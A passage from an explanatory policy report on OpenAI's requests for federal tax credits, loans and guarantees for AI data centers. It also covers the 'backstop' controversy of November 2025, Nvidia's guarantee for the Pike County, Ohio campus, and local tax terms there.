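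How much of the saving reached OpenAI through lower rent would depend on when it signed its lease. Owners still competing for its business might pass on much of the credit, but they could keep all of it if OpenAI had already signed at a fixed price. Under a general rule for investment credits, set out in the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 202530006* (2025), a landlord may instead elect to treat its tenant as the buyer of the property. The tenant could then claim the credit directly, but Congress would need to make clear whether a data center tenant could also take it in cash.

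A 35% credit on $10 billion of eligible spending would cost the government $3.5 billion. On all $500 billion of Stargate, it would cost $175 billion, more than four times the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for manufacturing grants. This figure is unrelated to the $175 billion in funds awaiting investment that the Blueprint mentions.

The tax credit on Stargate's first $500 billion would be at most $175 billion. Land and offices would not qualify under the present rules, and Congress might exclude projects already under way. The Treasury would also recover part of the money, because an owner cannot deduct the share of the cost covered by the credit. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable owner that received $3.5 billion would pay up to $735 million more in tax over the following years. The same adjustment would reduce the $175 billion to about $138 billion.

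The national cost could be much higher because any company that qualifies can claim a tax credit. The credit would come to about $235 billion if it applied to all of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment gives for this year's computing clusters. Some of that spending is abroad or would be ineligible, but the figure covers only one year. Data centers also need new chips far more often than chip factories need new buildings, so owners could claim the credit again with each replacement unless Congress limited it to the first set of chips.

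OpenAI justifies such costs by arguing that a broader credit would "lower the effective cost of capital" and help relieve shortages. The first claim is correct. If investors want a 9% return on a $10 billion data center, it has to earn $900 million a year after running costs. A 35% credit reduces their own investment to $6.5 billion, so the data center has to earn only $585 million a year. This simple calculation ignores depreciation and the delay before the credit is paid, but it shows how a credit can make a marginal project worth building. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, the credit only raises the investors' return, to almost 14%.

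The tax credit would relieve shortages only where it went to makers of scarce equipment, such as transformers. Lehane also wanted it to go to data center owners, whose extra orders would worsen the shortages while the new factories were being built.

### Loans for suppliers

In October, Lehane requested loans and loan guarantees to help manufacturers make transformers, switchgear, cables and equipment for long-distance power lines, and to cut waiting times "from years to months". He also wanted support in the markets for copper, aluminum, electrical steel, rare earths and chip inputs, which he said China distorts. OpenAI would gain because its landlords and power suppliers could get equipment sooner. The Treasury would bear the loss if a manufacturer failed to repay.

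He named two existing authorities for the first investments. Title III of the 1950 Defense Production Act lets the president make or guarantee loans, or commit to purchases, to expand American production of goods essential to national defense. The president generally has to find that industry would not supply the goods in time without help. President Biden already made such a finding for transformers and other grid parts in 2022.

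In March, Lehane had asked the government to use a different part of the same act, Title I, for data center turbines, transformers and switchgear. Title I lets the government move certain orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. That costs the Treasury little but adds no supply, so if a data center gets its transformer a year early, another buyer, perhaps a utility or a hospital, has to wait longer.

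The second authority is the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, which lends to energy and manufacturing projects and guarantees private loans to them. Its two most famous borrowers are Solyndra and Tesla. Solyndra, a maker of solar panels, received a $535 million loan guarantee in 2009 and went bankrupt two years later, leaving taxpayers with most of the loss. Tesla borrowed $465 million in 2010 to build electric cars and repaid it with interest in 2013, nine years early, and its shareholders kept nearly all of the large gain that followed.

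Cheap loans also do little about the Chinese competition Lehane described. A copper or rare-earth plant with a low-interest loan can still fail if Chinese producers cut prices below its costs. A guaranteed buyer protects it better, which is the best argument for his proposed reserve of raw materials. The government has already gone further with MP Materials, the rare-earth company in which it owns shares. In 2025 the Pentagon promised the company a minimum price for ten years in return for a share of the gains when prices are high.

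For transmission lines, Lehane named the same loan office, along with the Agriculture Department's rural utility loans and federal grid grants. He also asked Congress to expand federal "backstop-siting authority", the power to approve a line when a state will not. "Backstop" here refers to permitting and does not commit the government to cover anyone's losses.

### Conditions on public money

Bloomberg reported the tax credit request eleven days after Lehane signed the October letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended to AI* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), a commentary published soon after, says taxpayers are already underwriting the AI boom, just as the industry's demands for energy and land reach state and local budgets. It warns policymakers against "blank checks".

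The IRS can recover the present credit if a company breaks its conditions, but those conditions would fit data centers badly. The ten-year rule applies to companies that expand chip manufacturing in China, and a company that only owns data centers has no chip manufacturing to expand. The five-year rule could require a data center to stay in operation, but it would be hardest to enforce when an owner shuts down for lack of customers, because the owner may have no money to return. Neither rule gives the public a share of the profits or any use of the computers.

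The CHIPS Act's grants came with tougher terms. In 2023 the Commerce Department announced that chip makers receiving more than $150 million would have to share part of any returns far above their own projections. Officials could insist on this because they negotiated each grant. A tax credit goes automatically to every company that meets the rules, so Congress has to write any condition into the law.

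Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, cites the railroads as a precedent for one such condition, a duty of open access. In 1862, Congress gave land and lent government bonds to the companies building the first transcontinental railroad. In return, the companies had to carry mail, troops and government supplies at reasonable rates. Congress did not outlaw unreasonable rates for other customers, or favoritism among shippers, until 1887. By then the railroads had been built, and Congress could no longer offer the original subsidy in exchange for better terms.

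Applied to a data center, open access might mean that an owner taking the credit had to rent part of its capacity to universities, start-ups and rival AI companies on equal terms. The comparison with railroads is imperfect because a farmer in Kansas often had only one line within reach, while a computing customer can rent from several companies in many places. That weakens the case for imposing open access on every data center, but access could still be a condition of a subsidy, since any owner that disliked the terms could decline the money.

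OpenAI has accepted a similar principle. In the Blueprint, it described federal backstops as a model in which the government spends and the industry follows the government's rules. It separately proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute". Lehane repeated the university proposal in March, but he did not attach any such requirement to the tax credit in October.

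Congress would also have to decide whether an access rule applied to the owner or the tenant. If Oracle claimed the credit for chips it had already promised to OpenAI, it would have no spare capacity to offer anyone else. The rule would work only if the owner had to reserve some capacity before signing the lease, or if the tenant had to share what it rented. Either requirement would make the campus less valuable to OpenAI, which would have to weigh that against the lower rent.

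## The "backstop" remark, its withdrawal and the financing that followed

Lehane's October letter had asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers. On November 5, 2025, nine days after he signed it, Sarah Friar spoke at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference and appeared to want a guarantee for OpenAI's own spending. Within two days, she, Altman and the White House had all rejected the idea.

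### Friar's answer and her correction

Friar had been explaining that OpenAI needs the newest chips to keep its lead, and a lot of money to buy them. She said the company was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" help, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. The interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked what she meant. Friar replied, "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", and said it would lower the cost of financing and raise the "loan to value". When Krouse asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", Friar said, "Exactly."

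Loan to value is the share of an asset's price that a lender will advance. If a company is buying $10 billion of chips and lenders advance 60%, it must put in $4 billion of its own. If lenders will advance 85% with a guarantee, it needs only $1.5 billion, and $4 billion would be enough to buy almost $27 billion of chips. For a company that plans to spend far more than it earns, a higher loan to value can matter as much as a lower interest rate.

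Krouse then asked whether OpenAI was discussing such a guarantee with the White House. Friar said the White House regularly asked OpenAI for its expert view, but there was "nothing to announce, nothing that's going on right now".

That night she wrote on LinkedIn that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments". She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" that industrial capacity requires both the private sector and the government to play their part, but she did not say what the government's part should be.

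### Altman's post and the White House response

Altman published a much longer explanation on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI does "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". He also wrote that "taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions" and that OpenAI should be allowed to fail if it made mistakes it could not fix.

He was more favorable to two other kinds of support. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories, and had not formally applied for any. He also liked the idea of governments building and owning their own AI infrastructure, perhaps with cheaper capital, as long as the government received the gains. In both cases he judged the support by who would benefit, since a chip factory can supply many companies and a government-owned data center can earn money for taxpayers.

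When critics pointed to the October letter, Altman answered that rebuilding American production of chips, turbines, transformers and steel would help many industries and was very different from guaranteeing OpenAI's loans. His answer fairly describes the loans Lehane requested for suppliers, but it poorly describes the tax credit for data center owners.

Altman also had to explain an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that came out on the day of his post. He had told Cowen that when something gets big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort". Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume* cited this against Friar's correction as evidence that OpenAI still expected a backstop. Altman said that he and Cowen had been discussing catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack using AI, not data center debts. Cowen had compared AI with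 nuclear power, where the government shares liability for accidents. But Altman's answer also mentioned "various financial crises" and the size of AI's economic impact, so it was broader than his explanation suggested. Still, he was making a prediction rather than asking for money.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on November 6 that there would be "no federal bailout of AI". He said the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. The next day, anonymous officials said a financial backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Neither statement ruled out tax credits, federal land or loans to suppliers.

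### What Friar probably meant

Friar said she had chosen a bad word. But she had also said "guarantee" and correctly described what a guarantee does to a loan, so her answer means the same thing without the word "backstop". Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* gives nearly the same wording. In her favor, she followed "Exactly" with "I think we're seeing that," and then praised the government for treating AI as a strategic asset. There was no federal guarantee for AI chips at the time, so she may have been answering a looser question about government support in general.

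She may also have been thinking of chip factories, since "chip investment" can mean building a factory or buying its products. That would match what Altman said the next day. But she had just been discussing how OpenAI would pay for the newest chips, and a factory that takes years to build would not solve that problem. A guarantee for the whole AI industry fits her words better. It would still cover OpenAI, probably as one of its largest users.

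The written record best supports the reading OpenAI denied, that Friar was describing something the company wanted. In a March letter, Lehane had listed guarantees and credit enhancement among ways to finance AI data centers, though he credited the ideas to the administration. By October, he was requesting loans and guarantees only for suppliers and transmission lines. The most likely explanation is that Friar endorsed an option OpenAI had favored in principle but was not pursuing at the time. If so, her correction retreated from the position in the March letter as well as from the word "backstop".

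The table compares OpenAI's earlier requests with Altman's statement that it did not want guarantees for its data centers.

| Earlier request | Does it fit the denial? |
|---|---|
| January: backstops for "AI public works" | Yes, if the government would own them; OpenAI did not say who would |
| March: guarantees, loans and credit enhancement for AI infrastructure | No, where the borrower was building a data center for OpenAI |
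| October: loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers | Yes, because suppliers would receive them |
| October: "Classified Stargate" for defense and intelligence | Yes, if the government owned it or simply bought computing time |
| October: AMIC for data center owners | Yes in wording, because a tax credit is not a guarantee; no in spirit, because private owners would keep the gains |

The tax credit is the most awkward of these for Altman. A guarantee on a risky $10 billion loan might have an expected cost of $500 million, while a 35% credit on a project of the same size costs $3.5 billion whether or not the project succeeds. OpenAI had publicly given up guarantees, which could well be the cheaper subsidy, while its request for the tax credit was still with the White House.

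Altman's statement about chip factories was also too narrow, because Lehane had asked in October for loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment as well. The statement is accurate only if Altman used "discussed" to mean conversations with officials and not written proposals.

### Warren's letters and the prospect of a rescue

On November 18, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and OSTP director Michael Kratsios. She asked what support they planned for AI companies and whether they had met with OpenAI about a backstop (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. The White House did not respond, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*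 (2026).

In that first letter, Warren blurred an important distinction between aid for OpenAI and aid for manufacturers. She wrote that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act loan guarantees or grants that could support its own risky data centers, but Lehane had requested them for manufacturers. The Treasury would therefore be taking a risk on a transformer company, for example, which could have many customers besides the companies that lease data centers to OpenAI.

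In her second letter, to Altman, Warren (2026) pointed out that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI without rejecting them for the AI industry, and that OpenAI would gain a great deal from industry-wide support. She asked whether the company stood by everything in the October letter, including the tax credit for data centers, and whether it would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She requested answers by February 13, 2026.

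Warren also estimated that OpenAI's revenue could fall $300 billion short of its $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. She assumed $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion. This leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, which would reduce the gap to $210 billion. But she also assumed that all revenue would be available for computing, when OpenAI has to pay its staff and other bills too. The estimate is reasonable evidence that OpenAI needs a lot of outside money, but it is too rough to show how much.

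She concluded that OpenAI appeared to want government help if it could not pay its bills. Lehane asked only for help with construction. But a loan guarantee blurs the difference, because it protects the lenders even if the borrower goes bankrupt.

*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that OpenAI will probably survive as long as customers keep paying, and that if it fails, it will disappear as other start-ups have. Albergotti sees a technology company as essentially a group of talented people, and thinks it is useful when failure disperses them. This nearly happened in 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and almost all of its employees threatened to join Microsoft.

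The argument is convincing for the company but less so for its data centers. Engineers can move to Microsoft in a week, but a half-empty building in Texas and the loans that paid for it would remain. Warren cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build for it. Albergotti himself quoted the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought that public backstops follow naturally if beating China really is a matter of survival. Officials who accept OpenAI's premise about China might find it hard to let data centers shut down.

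Sacks's answer was that other companies would step in if OpenAI failed. That holds if OpenAI fails because a rival has beaten it, since the rival will want more computers and can take over the leases. But if demand for AI falls everywhere, other companies won't step in because nobody will need the space.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI obtained the kind of guarantee Friar had described, but from Nvidia. It was for the campus in Pike County. The Wall Street Journal had reported in July that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion of lease and debt financing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. The final cap was $105 billion. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, linked the deal to fears of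 artificial demand for chips.

The guarantee shrank mostly because it covers less of the campus. The $105 billion applies to 4.25 GW of IT capacity, and Nvidia has an option to support roughly the other half. If the July figure was for all 8 GW, the guarantee per gigawatt fell by about a fifth, from about $31 billion to $25 billion.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, described how it works, based on Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission:

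1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy, which owns the site, tries to find another tenant at the same price.
3. If it cannot, it tries to sell.
4. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall, up to the cap.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever it paid.

Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed that one data center will be worth $12 billion. OpenAI defaults, no other company will pay the same rent, and SB Energy sells the data center for $7 billion. Nvidia pays SB Energy the $5 billion difference and can then demand that amount from OpenAI. That claim is valuable if OpenAI has left one site but is otherwise healthy. Nvidia would need the repayment most if OpenAI were bankrupt, but it might then recover very little.

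Dina's headline makes the guarantee sound more separate from the rent than it is. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said the guarantees cover "defined portions of lease and power payments", and that its exposure declines as OpenAI pays what it owes under the leases. Lenders value a data center mainly for the rent it can bring in, so guaranteeing its value largely means guaranteeing future rent.

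Each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease begins, so until then SB Energy and its backers bear the risk that construction runs late or over budget. The first of nine phases should open in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Each guarantee ends when its 20-year lease does, or earlier if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

SB Energy still had to raise the money when the deal was announced. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that the companies had not settled the financing structure. People familiar with the plans expected SB Energy to raise equity first, possibly from SoftBank or by selling shares to the public, and then to take out loans and perhaps issue bonds. Nvidia's promise makes that debt easier to sell, and Friar had wanted a guarantee for the same purpose.

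Nvidia is getting much more than a fee for its guarantee. Huang said the first 4.25 GW, which must use Nvidia's AI systems almost exclusively, could bring in as much as $200 billion of revenue. Nvidia can also afford a large loss, having made $63.7 billion in operating income in the three months to July 26. But if OpenAI stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia's chip sales would be falling too. A federal guarantor's tax revenue would also fall in a slump, and the government would have no chip sales to make the risk worthwhile.

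The deal supports Altman's denial in one respect, since OpenAI found a private guarantor for a very large project. It also weakens the argument that such projects need a federal guarantor, though a smaller AI company with less to offer Nvidia might find it harder to get a private one.

### The public contributions in Ohio

The campus still depends on public help, in forms that Altman's denial did not cover.

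| Contribution | Who provides it | Evidence and status |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the site | The federal government | Nvidia's announcement confirms it |
| Power | Japan funds it and the US government controls it, reportedly | A press report based on unnamed sources |
| 15-year property tax exemption | Pike County, Ohio | Proposed in non-binding terms |

SB Energy is developing the campus with the Departments of Energy and Commerce on both private and federal land, according to Nvidia's August announcement (2026). If OpenAI left, the government would not have to repay SB Energy's lenders, but it could have an unfinished or empty campus on its land.

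The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the US government controls the power for the first phase and that Japan is funding it separately under a trade deal that includes a $33 billion gas plant. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In the August announcement, Nvidia said only that SB Energy and SoftBank would build at least 10 GW of generation and invest at least $4.2 billion in the regional grid. At least 92% of the new power will come from natural gas, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026), which attributes the figure to the Energy Department.

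The Journal also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a say in who would get the power, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had talked to him about the project. If that is right, the government gave OpenAI something its rivals wanted and could not quickly get elsewhere. Altman wrote in November 2025 that governments should not pick winners and losers. Allocating power to one company is closer to picking a winner than offering a tax credit open to all of them, even if OpenAI pays the full price.

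Pike County's terms (2026) would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay $120 million in installments by September 2029, plus about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. With all 17 buildings operating, the annual payments would come to $92 million, and all payments would total $1.5 billion. The exemption would not apply to the power plants.

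The payments are probably much smaller than the tax they replace. If the annual property tax rate were 1.5%, the proposed payment of $5.4 million would equal the tax on a building worth $360 million. Nvidia is guaranteeing an average of almost $12 billion for each of the first nine data centers. That figure includes power payments and is not a taxable value, but a data center worth even a tenth of it would owe about $17 million a year, three times the proposed payment.

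The county would still be better off than with no campus, so the exemption is worth offering if SB Energy would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But SB Energy broke ground in March, and OpenAI signed its lease in August, months before the county had agreed on terms. Federal land and a large supply of power were already strong reasons to choose Piketon, so the tax break may have changed little, unless the companies had been counting on it from the start.

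Other payments negotiated by local officials bring the package to $3 billion to $4 billion, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). These payments are partly tied to further tax breaks. SB Energy would pay $300 million up front if a new port authority exempted construction materials from sales tax. The company would also guarantee at least $1.5 billion in local sales tax or equivalent payments over 15 years, but the conditions are still under discussion with the state.

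The county would bear some of the risk that OpenAI fails. The $120 million is due whether or not any building is running, but the annual payments are for "operational" buildings, so the county might receive no annual payment for an empty building that is still exempt from tax. A final agreement could prevent that by requiring payment for every completed building.

The county commissioners approved the non-binding terms on November 18, 2026, hours after negotiators finished them at 1:30 a.m. (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The county's lawyer said no money would arrive until the two sides signed a definitive agreement. About 100 residents filled a public meeting on the terms on November 24, and at the end of the month negotiators still had not settled some of the numbers.
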